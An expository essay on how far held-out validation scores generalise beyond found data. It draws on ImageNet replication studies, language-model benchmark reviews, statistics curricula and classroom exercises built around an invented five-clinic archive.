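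Two further assumptions matter less. Researchers dispute whether such data follow an exact power law, as Nickel acknowledges, but an analyst can count the viewers with fewer than k ratings without assuming one. Nickel also assumes that ratings contain no noise. Adding noise would probably strengthen the conclusion, because it takes more ratings to learn the tastes of somebody who rates the same film differently on different days.

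The theorem therefore shows precisely how data can leave a question open, which is much weaker than proving that testing on passive data is useless. A sixth clinic is like a viewer with no ratings. Without an assumption connecting that clinic to the other five, the archive is compatible with almost any error rate there.

### Incomes in four American states

Nickel's argument starts from a distribution S that produces the data. Höltgen and Williamson deny that data about people come from a true distribution, and they support their case with an experiment on census data from the four largest American states. They trained pairs of models to predict people's incomes, one on records from 2017 and the other on the same records plus those from 2014 to 2016. They then used both models to make predictions for people surveyed in 2018.

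When two of the best-tuned models were trained on different years, about 10% of their predictions differed by at least 10%, although the two models were about equally accurate. More finely adjusted models disagreed more often, despite being about as accurate as the best-tuned ones. Disagreement was also greater in smaller states.

Höltgen and Williamson think that, without a true distribution, neither of two such predictions can be called closer to a person's true chance, because the "true" chance depends on which years the analyst counts as the population. It also depends on how the analyst describes the person. A woman's risk of lung cancer could be the rate among people of her age, among smokers of her age, or among smokers of her age with her diet, and with enough details she is the only person left in the group.

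The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it appears. The four-year models had about four times as much training data, so the pairs differed in more than their choice of population. Finer models disagreed more, which suggests that some of the disagreement is ordinary instability in fitting. Training two models on different halves of the 2017 data would show how much they disagree when the population stays the same.

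The practical part of the case is stronger. Austria's public employment service used a statistical model to help allocate job training, and it answered critics by saying that the predictions followed people's "real chances on the labour market". The service could have chosen different years, variables and categories, and some job seekers would then have received different scores. Its answer makes those choices look like technical details in measuring a fact.

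### A useful fiction

One reply is that a true distribution is an idealisation, and science has many useful ones. Geometry, for example, is useful even though no drawn line is perfectly straight. Höltgen and Williamson concede part of this by accepting the idealisation for stable systems such as gambling devices, and they think many languages may be stable enough for it too.

Their own results also support the reply. Changing the training years barely affected average accuracy, so someone who only wants to know how often a model will be right next year may lose little by treating both periods as if they came from one distribution. This assumption does more harm when someone takes the prediction for one person to be that person's real risk.

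It is reasonable to allow the fiction of a true distribution as long as the analyst can name the people it stands for. "The error rate under the true distribution" is too vague to check, but people could eventually measure "the error rate among all patients of these five clinics next year."

### The steps from a score to a claim

Freiesleben and Zezulka, who took their conditions for acting on a score from educational testing, use the same theory to work out how much a claim adds to a score. They write

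M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A is a set of added assumptions, and I is the inference. They divide ambitious inferences into smaller steps, each with its own conditions.

| Step | What it infers | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Expected error on new cases of the same kind | Test data independent of the model; i.i.d. cases; enough of them |
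| Extrapolation | Performance on other relevant benchmarks | Similar results on related tasks and data; scores informative about other measures of error |
| Conceptualisation | Performance on the task in general, such as classifying images | The benchmark captures the task; the data represent its categories; the measure of error reflects success |
| Predictability | The best performance anyone could achieve | Varied models and enough data; no important information missing |
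| Decision | That people should act on the score in a certain way | Sensible weighing of benefits and harms; fairness between groups; no worse side effects |

These conditions are sufficient, but weaker ones are sometimes enough. For example, random sampling from a finite population can replace the i.i.d. assumption, which is how the group generalized from 300 records to the rest of the archive.

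To use the scheme, researchers state the inference they want, list its conditions, look for evidence for and against each one, and then narrow the inference to fit the evidence. Freiesleben and Zezulka compare the steps to the spans of a bridge, where strong spans can't make up for one that fails.

The low scores in the Fragile Families Challenge do not establish how predictable the outcomes are, because that would require data with no important information missing. Researchers later interviewed 40 of the children and their families and found important information that the survey had not recorded. For example, one teenager had better grades than the models predicted because she had a strong support network outside her immediate family.

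The table has no step for causes. A researcher who wants to make a causal claim has to build a separate bridge.

### ImageNet, built twice

ImageNet is a good test of the scheme because researchers have checked several of the scheme's steps on it. Models tested on the benchmark sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and for years researchers used their scores to measure progress in computer vision.

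In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) describe the rebuilt test set on which accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. They took 10,000 new pictures from the same website and a similar period, and hired online workers to check the labels as the original team had done. The table shows four of the models they tested.

| Model | Accuracy on the original test set | Accuracy on the new one | Drop in points |
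|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

Recht and colleagues explained the drop with the help of the very fiction that Höltgen and Williamson criticise. They supposed that the old test set S came from a true distribution D and the new one, S′, from a slightly different distribution D′. Writing L for a model's error, they split the change into three parts:

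L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

The first bracket is the effect of years of tuning models to the old test set, the second is the difference between the two kinds of photographs, and the third is chance. With 10,000 photographs, chance could account for about one point. Tuning should have affected later models most, because their designers had seen more earlier results, yet the later and better models lost slightly less, which leaves the difference between the photographs as the explanation. The fiction was useful here because it separated explanations the researchers could then check, even though they admit that people typically lack a precise definition of either distribution.

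*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains why the new photographs were harder. Recht and colleagues had tried to match the two sets on the share of workers who accepted each photograph's label, using about ten workers per photograph. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching coins. If someone has a pile of fair coins and a pile rigged to always land heads, and flips every coin ten times, about one fair coin in 1,000 will land heads every time and look like a rigged one. On further flips, that coin will land heads only half the time.

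The new candidate photographs were harder on average than those in ImageNet, so a high acceptance rate for one of them was more likely to be due to which workers happened to judge it. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each photograph to 40 workers, the average acceptance rate was 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new one. After they corrected for this bias, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Repeated tuning can therefore account for only a small part of the original drop.

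Generalisation has held up fairly well for ImageNet, but absolute accuracy does not carry over even to photographs that a careful team chose to match the originals. The research group could make a similar mistake if it picked a sixth clinic because a few dozen of its records resembled those of the other five. Some of that resemblance would be luck, so the clinic would turn out to be less similar than it looked.

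Model rankings extrapolate better than accuracy does. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a 2019 study in which 16 models kept almost the same order on other image tasks. In a 2026 study, six learning algorithms that had improved results on ImageNet brought similar gains when researchers trained them on a different collection called ImageNot.

Conceptualisation is weaker. Each ImageNet photograph has one official label, though about a fifth of them could reasonably have several. The contest counted a prediction as correct if the label was among the model's five guesses. For a photograph of a miniature schnauzer, the guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" would count as correct, while five sensible guesses about the dog and the street behind it could count as wrong.

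Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better at classifying images, but not about how often they will be right. This seems fair. A ranking is enough for tracking progress in research, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether the best model is good enough for a particular job.

### Language-model benchmarks

People are tempted to make larger claims from language-model benchmarks than from ImageNet, often on a weaker basis. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 such benchmarks from leading conferences. It describes a benchmark's questions as a sample from a much larger set that could have tested the same ability. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling for any of their questions, and only 7.0% relied on it entirely. Another 12.3% relied entirely on data that happened to be easy to get. Only 16.0%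 used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The exact percentages are uncertain because reviewers who coded the same articles agreed only moderately. Even the 7.0% may be too high, because a random sample of questions from a convenient website need not represent legal reasoning or mathematics.

The choice of questions can matter in ways that are hard to see from a score. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, an American mathematics contest that benchmark makers often reuse. Contestants can't use calculators, so the problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model could do well on them and still make mistakes with larger numbers.

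*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the American standards agency NIST, deals with this ambiguity by separating two quantities. ExecutiveGov explains that *benchmark accuracy* is performance on a fixed set of questions, while *generalised accuracy* is an estimate for a broader population of similar questions. This is Deming's distinction between the box of bolts and the machine. If a model answers 240 of 300 questions correctly in one run, its score for that run is exactly 80%. As an estimate for the broader population, the 80% has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points, but only if the 300 questions are like a random draw from that population.

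An evaluator with a large pool of questions can create a real sampling model by selecting questions with known probabilities, as *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends. This is easy when the evaluator decides what to ask. It is much harder with conversations from actual use, because people often grade the ones that somebody complained about. Suppose users reject 20% of a model's answers, and graders are twice as likely to see a rejected answer as an accepted one. Rejected answers then make up a third of the graded sample. Grading more conversations in the same way would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

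Some benchmark makers now state the limits of their results. *SQBench* (2026) tests models on 220 workplace tasks from finance, industry, healthcare and public administration. It states that the tasks are not a statistically representative sample of what organisations do, and that the results for these industries describe performance only within this set of tasks. It also acknowledges that, with one run of each task per configuration, it can't estimate how much a score would vary between runs.

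Other limits concern the ability a benchmark is meant to measure. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) cites Freiesleben and Zezulka and claims to measure only observed performance, not underlying competence, though the word "understanding" in its title suggests more. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) warns against inferring from a narrow benchmark that a model is broadly competent in an occupation. For example, passing a bar exam does not show that a model can find out what a client's problem is, which a lawyer also has to do.

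These warnings don't mean that the models lack the abilities in question. A low score supports a broad conclusion no better than a high one does, so it is also a mistake to infer from a few failed puzzles that a model can't reason. Freiesleben and Zezulka say that a claim about such an ability needs a theory of what the ability is and which tasks reveal it. Researchers have argued about this for decades in the study of human intelligence, so a quick answer for language models seems unlikely.

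### A scope statement for the archive

A *scope statement* specifies which cases a result covers. Pescott and colleagues ask researchers to state at least the quantity they estimated and its target population, to describe the cases they studied, and to explain how cases came to be included or missing and what was wrong with the measurements. Psychologists use a similar statement, called Constraints on Generality. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) asks authors to justify how they selected benchmark problems and, if they did not select them randomly, to discuss what that means for their conclusions.

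Such statements can easily become boilerplate. "Our findings may not generalise to other settings" is true of every study, so it doesn't help readers judge this one. A good statement gives readers something they can check or do. For the invented archive, it might read as follows.

The model predicts whether a patient will return to the same clinic within 30 days. The research group drew 1,200 records at random from 10,000 at five clinics, fitted the model to 900 of them, and tested it once on the other 300. The model was wrong for 36 of the 300, or 12%, while always predicting "no" would be wrong for about 20%. The 95% interval for its error rate on the 9,100 records outside the training set is 8.6% to 16.2%. This interval does not apply to other clinics, because the five clinics volunteered and the group does not know how they differ from those that did not. When the group fitted the model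 to four clinics and tested it on the fifth, the error rate ranged from 11% to 28%, and at the worst clinic the model made more mistakes in the test than always predicting "no". A new clinic should therefore test the model on a random sample of its own records before relying on it. All the records come from a single year, and the group has not tested the model on later patients, so clinics that use it should compare its predictions with actual returns every month and test it again after any change in their admission rules or billing codes. The error rate measures disagreement with the clinics' files, not how well the model identifies patients who are ill. The files do not show visits to other clinics or deaths at home, and one clinic may have entered some planned check-ups as returns. The group filled in missing blood pressure readings with the average from the training records. The group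 did not study why patients return, so nobody should order or cancel a test because the model gives it a large weight.

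## What courses teach about the scope of conclusions

The scope statement for the clinic archive combines ideas that students usually learn in separate courses. Statistics instructors teach how a random sample supports a conclusion about a population, and data science instructors teach how to split data into training and test sets. A student can do well in both without learning to identify which patients a held-out error rate describes.

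Many students take only one statistics course. In the fall of 2010 alone, 508,000 students took a first statistics course at an American college, according to the American Statistical Association's *Guidelines for Assessment and Instruction in Statistics Education (GAISE) College Report 2016* (2016). Most of them will have to work out for themselves whatever that course leaves out about the scope of conclusions.

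### Which list did the sample come from?

The 2016 guidelines advise teachers to begin most examples by asking whether the study used "random sampling, random assignment, both, or neither", the four cells of the two-by-two table of designs. Under the guidelines, students should also be able to distinguish probability sampling from other kinds, so that they can recognise when a result extends to the population.

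This is a good rule that prevents a lot of careless generalising. But for the archive the answer is "neither", and the rule provides no further guidance. The rule becomes confusing when an instructor introduces test sets.

Suppose two students who know the rule interpret the 12% error rate from the archive's random split. One remembers that the five clinics volunteered and concludes that the 12% applies only to the 300 patients tested. This is too strict, because the 12% is a sound estimate for all 9,100 records outside the training set. The other remembers that the software drew the test records at random and concludes, much too generously, that the model is wrong for 12% of patients in general.

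Neither student asked which list the software drew from. Random sampling supports a conclusion about the cases on that list. In a typical textbook example, the list is also the population of interest, such as all the students at a university, so a student can get every exercise right without noticing that the list and the population can differ.

### Two pictures of inference

Statisticians have argued about whether the first course should present inference as a step from sample to population. In *Statistical Inference*, Kass (2011) objected that this picture misrepresents what statisticians do. He preferred a diagram that places the data in a real world and the models in a theoretical one, and he stressed the assumptions that connect the two. In *Rejoinder* (2011), he added that the big issues in practice are the effects of those assumptions and the likely behaviour of the procedures, rather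 than the old quarrel between Bayesians and frequentists.

Kass's picture is attractive for found data because nobody has to pretend that the data were drawn from a population. Robert McCulloch of the University of Texas agreed with Kass. In *Discussion of "Statistical Inference"*, McCulloch (2011) described telling students that the independence of financial returns "is a big assumption with serious consequences". He also wanted students of more complex models to know the difference between predicting from passive observation of a system and predicting the effect of an untried intervention. Students need this distinction to see why a good prediction of who returns to a clinic doesn't show how to prevent returns.

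Hal Stern (2011) defended the sample-and-population picture in a comment, objecting that Kass's diagram leaves out where the data come from. He wanted people who will never become statisticians to ask whether a memory experiment on college sophomores supports a conclusion about all Americans. The Canadian government had also just proposed making the long form of its census optional. Stern thought that anyone who had learned the sample-and-population picture would see the problem with this, and that Kass's diagram would be little help.

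Stern conceded that the old picture fails in many situations and that regression, for example, is hard to explain with it. His solution was to teach the old picture first and bring in Kass's when students reach a problem where the old one fails.

This order suits found data well. Students who start with Kass's picture might fit a reasonable model to the archive and state its assumptions without ever asking why the archive contains these five clinics. The old picture teaches them to ask, but once they learn that the clinics volunteered, it gives them no way to draw conclusions about other clinics. They need Kass's picture to say what would have to be true of a sixth clinic for the model to work there.

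Stern's comment recommends posterior predictive checks, which compare the actual data with data simulated from the fitted model. It doesn't discuss held-out prediction. The checks can show that a model fits the archive badly, but like a random split they use only the archive, so they can't show whether the archive resembles anything else.

### Kaplan's ten weeks

In *Teaching Stats for Data Science*, Kaplan (2018) proposes rebuilding the introductory statistics course around large observational data sets. He argues that the usual topics date from the first half of the twentieth century, when data were scarce and came from small experiments. His course has ten blocks of about a week each. Students begin with data tables and graphs, train models in the fourth block, and use the bootstrap in the seventh. They study prediction error in the eighth and cross-validation in the ninth. They don't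 reach the question "What is a representative sample?" until the tenth block, which also covers causation.

Kaplan has two reasons for this. First, when data are plentiful, holding some out is simpler than the traditional approach, which measures errors on the data used for fitting and then applies degrees of freedom and t-distributions to correct for the resulting optimism. Second, by the tenth week students have the tools to study biased sampling themselves, for instance by drawing biased samples on a computer.

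The simplification is useful, but it means that students calculate intervals and compare models for three weeks before anyone asks them whom the data represent. In the seventh block they learn that a confidence interval is the range covering 95% of the bootstrap results. In the ninth, Kaplan runs 50 rounds of cross-validation on each of two models that predict height from age and sex, and again calls the ranges of the scores confidence intervals. The ranges don't overlap, which is good evidence that the more flexible model predicts better for these people. But each round only reshuffles the same people, so the ranges don't show how the scores would vary with different people.

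This does little harm in Kaplan's example, because the heights come from a national health survey that selects its participants by random sampling. A student who repeats the exercise on the archive will get equally tidy ranges, and nothing in the output will show that they lack the support of random sampling.

Another of Kaplan's examples could link prediction to causation. Researchers interviewed British voters in the early 1970s and found out 20 years later who had died. Of the smokers, 23.9% had died, compared with 31.4% of everyone else. Smoking looks protective only because the comparison ignores age, and Kaplan uses the example to teach students to take other variables into account. An instructor could return to it in the week on cross-validation. A model that gives smokers a lower chance of dying would predict fairly well for voters held out at random, since the smokers among them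 would also have died less often, but this would not show that smoking helps people live longer.

### Berkeley's random samples

Data 8, the first-year data science course at the University of California, Berkeley, takes nearly the opposite approach. *Interleaving Computational and Inferential Thinking* (Adhikari, DeNero and Jordan, 2021) describes the course's three parts. Students first learn to program and draw graphs, then learn inference from random samples, and only then make predictions.

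One example concerns whether juries represent the city they come from. Students have a measurement, such as age, for 100 jurors and 100 people from the population. They make a histogram for each group and add up the differences between the bars, which might come to 0.7. To see whether chance could produce a total this large, they pool the 200 numbers, shuffle them, split them into two new groups of 100, and recalculate the total. After many shuffles, they can see whether 0.7 is unusual.

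The instructors state that this assumes exchangeability. They report that students need little prompting to spot weaknesses in the setup. This is encouraging because working with the archive mostly requires looking for the assumption behind a calculation.

In the last part of Data 8, students put confidence intervals around the estimated accuracy of their classifiers. These intervals are easy to interpret because the tables in the course "describe uniform random samples". If a student bootstraps the archive's 300 test records, which are found data with 36 errors, the interval for the error rate will run from about 8% to 16%. The interval would be the same if the 300 records had the same 36 errors but came from a random sample of all the patients in the region. The two cases support different conclusions, so the student has to know how the records were collected to interpret the interval.

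Berkeley's students work with messier data in a later course, Data 100. In one project they predict how long taxi rides in Manhattan will take, and find very few rides on January 23, 2016, because a record 27 inches of snow had fallen. Adhikari and colleagues use the snowstorm to show why students should explore data before modelling. It would also be a good way to teach scope. A random split will probably put some of the few snow-day rides in the training set. Holding out the whole day instead would test how well the model predicts rides on a kind of day missing from its training data, which is closer to what a taxi company would want to know about the next blizzard.

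### A business course without random samples

Vijay Mehrotra teaches business students a seven-week course in predictive analytics, formerly called "Applied Business Statistics". In INFORMS's *Data for the 99 Percent* (2019), he lists what he has dropped from the course, including "a formal definition of a random sample" and detailed treatments of confidence intervals and p-values. Students instead learn to avoid overfitting, divide data into training and validation sets, and combine several models. They finish with a contest to predict the value of a portfolio.

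Mehrotra's main reason is that these ideas matter less for prediction than for explanation. He also says he is trying to produce professionals who can work with data and understand how a business gets value from it, not data scientists. Even so, he admits to a "nagging feeling" that he is doing it wrong.

The case for dropping p-values is fairly strong. Mehrotra cites a 2013 paper pointing out that in very large data sets p-values quickly go to zero, even for effects of no practical importance. The case for dropping random sampling is weaker, because a random partition into training and validation sets is itself a random sample from the company's own file. Students who don't know this can carry out the partition correctly and still not know what population the score applies to.

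Business users are especially likely to need that knowledge. One of Mehrotra's students wrote in a thank-you note that he now felt able to "predict future outcomes", but a validation set drawn at random from last year's customers gives no direct evidence about next year's. Mehrotra could probably address this without restoring the formal definition by having students also test their models on data from the most recent months.

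### Complaints about the first course

At the National Academies workshop where Joseph Hogan spoke of found data, several statisticians blamed introductory statistics courses for the way researchers handle large data sets. Cosma Shalizi of Carnegie Mellon University said that big data had exposed the simplifying assumptions of those courses, not a fault in statistical inference. With 20 million measurements, every coefficient that isn't exactly zero will appear significant. And more data won't help if the variables collected can't determine the quantity of interest. Shalizi said statisticians had always known such things but had let the simplified version become the norm outside their field.

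Kass, who chaired the panel, complained that researchers treat statistics as a search for the right test, partly because instructors teach it as a series of tests. He wanted courses to spend more time on principles. Bin Yu called the existing curriculum "flat" and suggested arranging it so that core principles lead into more detailed topics. Hogan wanted courses to cover causal conclusions from observational data, and thought some of this would be easy to add.

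Kass also suggested that data unsuited to a researcher's question may be well suited to a different one. A student who can't estimate the model's error rate for the region can still estimate it for the archive, or find out how much it varies among five clinics. Courses that teach only whether an inference is allowed give students no practice in finding a related question they can answer with the data.

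In his remark about found data, Hogan also urged funding agencies to support research on how to design studies that yield meaningful conclusions from such data. If researchers are still working this out, it's not surprising that first courses have no standard lesson on it.

### The guidelines of 2016 and 2026

The GAISE guidelines, which the American Statistical Association first endorsed in 2005, warn in their 2016 edition that large data sets often come from observational studies that "may not be a random sample from a defined population", which makes standard inference inappropriate. They recommend making proper use of graphs in such cases. This advice is sensible but incomplete. A graph of error rates by clinic would show that clinic E is different, but a student couldn't tell from it what to claim about a sixth clinic.

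In September 2026, Amstat News' *2026 Guidelines for Assessment and Instruction in Statistics and Data Science Education* (2026) announced that a new edition of the guidelines would launch later in the fall. The new edition, renamed to reflect the addition of data science, is a website with ten recommendations, and it gives scope more prominence than before. The American Statistical Association's *Recommendations for Introductory Statistics and Introductory Data Science* tells instructors to emphasise communication "with attention to the scope and limitations of conclusions". Students should explain the provenance of their data, meaning their "source, completeness, validity, relevance, and currency", and how it affects the conclusions. A recommendation on ethics says that analysts must understand where the data came from and whether they are fit for the purpose before starting work.

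These are the right demands for found data. A student who followed them would find out why the five clinics volunteered and how each one records a return. But the demands are general, and the more specific parts of the website don't connect them to prediction. In *Recommendation 2*, Stoudt, Piercey and colleagues suggest 12 assignments on communicating results. In one, students consider who might be missing from a small sample, but none of the assignments involves a held-out score.

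The website also has the American Statistical Association's *Introductory Statistics Courses*, a list of ten things students should be able to do after a first statistics course. These include explaining the importance of random sampling and random assignment, and describing the role of random variation in generalising from a sample to a population. Students should also be able to "use statistical models, such as linear regression, for prediction". None of the outcomes covers training and test data or any other way of checking predictions on new cases, so a student could meet the prediction outcome by putting a number into an equation. The list also does not repeat the 2016 warning about large data sets that are not random samples.

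The writers may have expected data science courses to cover test sets. But the American Statistical Association's guidelines for those courses, *Introductory Data Science Courses*, consist of two general sentences and a notice that the section is under development. The association has also invited suggestions on introductory data science.

Part of the difficulty is that data science has no standard first course. *Emerging Models for a Second Undergraduate Course in Data Science* notes that a student can transfer credit for introductory statistics between almost any two American colleges, but that data science courses are not standardised in this way. Meyer and Çetinkaya-Rundel (2025) base their advice on the large introductory course at Duke University, but offer it as a flexible blueprint. Broatch and Beckman (2025), in *Identifying Core Competencies in Introductory Data Science for a Diverse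 Student Audience*, are reviewing syllabi and interviewing instructors to find out what these courses have in common.

### An order for the ideas

These courses need little new material to close the gap, because each necessary idea is already taught in at least one of them. The main task is to arrange the ideas so that each prepares students for the next.

| Idea | Question about the archive |
|---|---|
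| Origin and target | How did these records get here, and whose returns do we want to predict? |
| A random draw from a list | What can 400 records drawn from the archive show about all 10,000? |
| Training cases, test cases and a baseline | Does the model beat "always no" on records it has not seen? |
| The random split as a draw | Which other records does the 12% describe? |
| Splits that imitate the new case | How well does the model do at a clinic left out of the training? |
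| Assumptions that link the data to other cases | What would have to be true of a sixth clinic? |
| Prediction and intervention | Would banning the blood test prevent any returns? |

As Stern points out, the question of where the data came from comes first because every later answer depends on it. Kaplan is right that students can study biased sampling more thoroughly once they can simulate it, but an instructor can take a few minutes in the first week to ask where the data came from and leave the simulations for later.

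Courses should teach random draws before test sets, as Data 8 does, so that students can recognise the random split as another draw from a list. The instructor has to say this explicitly, because students who have just learned that random samples represent populations will otherwise tend to assume that a random test set represents the population too.

Students can then change the split. Once they have seen the same model's error rate rise from 12% on random records to 28% at clinic E, a natural question is what differs between the clinics, which leads to the assumptions in Kass's picture. Asking about assumptions earlier is less effective, because "the cases are i.i.d." sounds like a technicality until students have seen an error rate more than double. Causal questions can come last, as in Kaplan's course, but students who leave before the final week will miss them.

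To make time for all this, instructors have to cut other material. The 2026 recommendations include spending less time on complex formulas and distribution tables, and Kaplan would drop most of the technical detail around the t-test. In a seven-week course like Mehrotra's, an instructor could teach the first four ideas with one data set and no formulas, then split the data once by date to introduce the fifth.

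Kaplan does not compare the new course with one taught in a different order. Likewise, the only argument for the order in the table is that some of the ideas are hard to understand without the others.

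## Exercises that show students where held-out validation fails

Learning to judge a predictive model is harder than learning to build one, even for statistics teachers. In *The Use of Algorithmic Models to Develop Secondary Teachers' Understanding*, Zieffler and colleagues (2021) filmed 13 high school teachers over five days of training in classification trees, chains of yes-or-no questions that end in a prediction. The teachers soon learned to read a tree and calculate its accuracy. But when asked whether a tree with 73% accuracy was good, most groups did not compare it with 53%, the accuracy of always predicting the more common answer. One group compared it to a school grade and called 70% "a C minus". Many teachers also merged the test data with the training data and adjusted the tree to fit both.

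The five exercises below give students practice in judging models. A teacher can run the first with a few lines of code and the second with pencil and paper.

### One hundred useless predictors

The teacher generates 1,000 cases, each with an outcome and 100 predictors, all drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 1. The predictors therefore contain no information about the outcome. The course page *Sample Splitting* has R code for this.

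Students fit a linear regression with all 100 predictors and compare it with always predicting the mean. They score both on the 1,000 cases used for fitting, then on 1,000 new ones. Finally, they ignore the new cases, split the original 1,000 in half at random, fit on one half and score on the other. The table gives the mean squared errors from the page's run and the regression's theoretical average over many runs.

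| Scored on | Regression | Mean only | Regression, average over many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 training cases | 0.902 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 new cases | 1.05 | 0.981 | 1.11 |
| The held-out half | 1.29 | 1.01 | 1.25 |

The averages come from two formulas. With n training cases, the expected training error is 1 − 101/n, because the regression fits 100 slopes and an intercept to noise. The expected error on new cases is

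(1 + 1/n)(n − 2)/(n − 102)

where n is 1,000 in the second row and 500 in the third. The held-out half gives a worse score than the new sample because the model had only half as many training cases.

The exercise shows why it is a mistake to judge a model by its training error. A student who saw only the first row would report that the predictors explain about 10% of the variation.

A follow-up exercise, on another course page also titled *Sample Splitting*, shows the opposite mistake. It simulates 300 cases in which the outcome depends on all 100 predictors. When the data are split in half, a regression on one predictor has a held-out error of 2.21, and a regression on all 100 has an error of 2.43. Students would be wrong to conclude that the other 99 predictors have no effect. The smaller model predicts better because 150 training cases are too few to estimate 100 effects well.

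### Six clinics and their street numbers

In the simulations above, the held-out cases come from the same source as the cases to be predicted. In this exercise, that depends on how the data are split. The simulation uses the decimals of π (14159 26535…) as its random digits so that every student gets the same numbers.

1. The first six decimals set the typical wait at six clinics, A to F.
2. The next 24 decimals, four for each clinic, belong to individual patients. A patient's wait in days is three times the clinic's digit plus the patient's own. The first patient at clinic A waits 3 × 1 + 6 = 9 days.
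3. The next 12 decimals, taken in pairs, are the clinics' street numbers. They have nothing to do with the waits.

The model's only input is the clinic's street number. It predicts the mean wait of the training patients whose clinic has the nearest number. If the training set includes other patients of the same clinic, it uses their waits.

Students first hold out one patient at random, and the class can try all 24 choices. For the first patient at clinic A, the model predicts the mean of the other three waits there, 7.33 days, and is off by 1.67 days. Then students hold out one whole clinic at a time. When clinic A is held out, clinic F has the nearest street number, so the model predicts 11.25 days for all four patients at A.

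| Clinic | Street number | Waits in days | Mean error, one patient held out | Prediction with the clinic held out | Mean error, clinic held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 9, 8, 6, 8 | 1.2 | 11.25 | 3.5 |
| B | 28 | 20, 21, 19, 21 | 1.0 | 19.5 | 1.0 |
| C | 84 | 6, 5, 6, 11 | 2.7 | 31.5 | 24.5 |
| D | 19 | 19, 21, 17, 21 | 2.0 | 20.25 | 1.5 |
| E | 71 | 31, 30, 30, 35 | 2.3 | 11.25 | 20.25 |
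| F | 69 | 9, 8, 13, 15 | 3.7 | 31.5 | 20.25 |
| Mean | | | 2.1 | | 11.8 |

A baseline that always predicts the mean of the training patients has an error of 7.9 days when one patient is held out and 9.1 days when a clinic is held out. The model is therefore far better than the baseline when one patient is held out, but worse when a clinic is.

The teacher then asks for explanations of the gap, and the class tests them. Someone will probably suggest that the grouped split leaves less training data, 20 patients instead of 23. To check this, students can hold out four patients from four different clinics, which also leaves 20. The error averaged over all such choices is still 2.1 days.

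Students may also suggest that the street numbers happened to be unlucky. The six numbers can be assigned to the six clinics in 720 ways. The random split gives 2.1 days for every assignment, while the grouped split averages 11.3 days, so luck explains very little.

The remaining explanation is that the model used the street number to identify the clinic. It could then base predictions on that clinic's other patients, but it had learned nothing that applies to an unfamiliar clinic. Reporting 2.1 days as the expected error at a seventh clinic is a mistake, because that figure applies only to further patients at these six.

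Clinics B and D show how a small grouped test can mislead. They are neighbours on the street and happen to have similar waits, so the model does well when either is held out. A student who tested only on clinic B would find an error of one day and conclude that the model works at new clinics.

### A contest with a second hidden test set

Many instructors run prediction contests on Kaggle. Polak and Cook (2021), in *Do data competitions improve learning?*, advise instructors to divide the data at random into training and test sets, provide a baseline model, and ask students to explain their own models in a report. But if the test sets for the public and final scores come from the same random split, the scores can't show how a model does on data from elsewhere. *How to Host a Data Competition* (2019) warns that a winning entry can fit the data provided so closely that it fails on the host's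 real problem.

The remedy is a second hidden test set from another place or year. For example, the teacher could use apartment rents from one city, with the following year's rents as the second set.

1. Give the teams most of the first year's records, and keep a random part as the first hidden set.
2. Collect the finished models.
3. Tell the teams where the second set comes from, without showing it. Each team forecasts its error on both sets and gives a reason for any difference.
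4. Reveal the scores, along with the baseline's, and award points for the forecasts as well as the models.

To make the forecast, students have to think about what might change. If rents rise, for instance, a model fitted to last year's rents will tend to underestimate them. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented average errors, as percentages of the rent).

| | First year | Following year |
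|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20% | 26% |
| Team P | 10% | 19% |
| Team Q | 11% | 14% |

Team P wins on the first set but loses on the second. The second set is harder for everyone, so students should also compare each team with the baseline. Team P's model removed 50% of the baseline's error in the first year and 27% in the second, while Team Q's removed 45% and 46%. Students shouldn't assume that the winner of a random split will also win the next year. They also shouldn't treat these changes as typical, since one later year is only one trial.

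Collecting the models before students see the new data matters because students may otherwise revise them. In *Introducing High School Statistics Teachers to Predictive Modelling and APIs*, Fergusson and Pfannkuch (2022) had six New Zealand teachers work in pairs to predict film critics' scores from the public's ratings. The teachers built their models on films with "star" in the title, discussed how well the models would work for films with "war" in the title, and then tested them on those films and on films with "love" in the title. The researchers had meant the models to stay the same, but every pair changed the width of its prediction intervals in response to the new films, so those films were no longer a fair test.

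For a version without computers, Engel, Erickson and Martignon (2019) describe a deck of 48 cards giving the height, weight and age of football and handball players. Students devise a rule for guessing each player's sport and test it on ten more cards. A teacher could then add ten cards from a youth league, where the players are shorter and lighter. With so few cards, a difference of one or two correct guesses means little.

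### A perfect score

The material for this exercise is a real study of student dropout. Paz (2025), in *When Administrative Networks Fail*, used the records of 1,343 civil engineering students at a public university in Argentina. The models were supposed to use only what the university knew by the end of a student's third semester. Paz held out the students of one entry year at a time and scored the models by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged students who drop out) with recall (the share of dropouts who are flagged):

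F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The first models had an F1 of 1.00, which means no mistakes at all.

The teacher shows the class this score, the definition of a dropout (someone who leaves without graduating) and a list of variables. Beside each variable, students write when the university would have known its value. They should find two that come too late, one recording whether the student was still enrolled after the third semester and the other whether the student graduated. Together these identify the dropouts, because a student who is no longer enrolled and has not graduated has dropped out.

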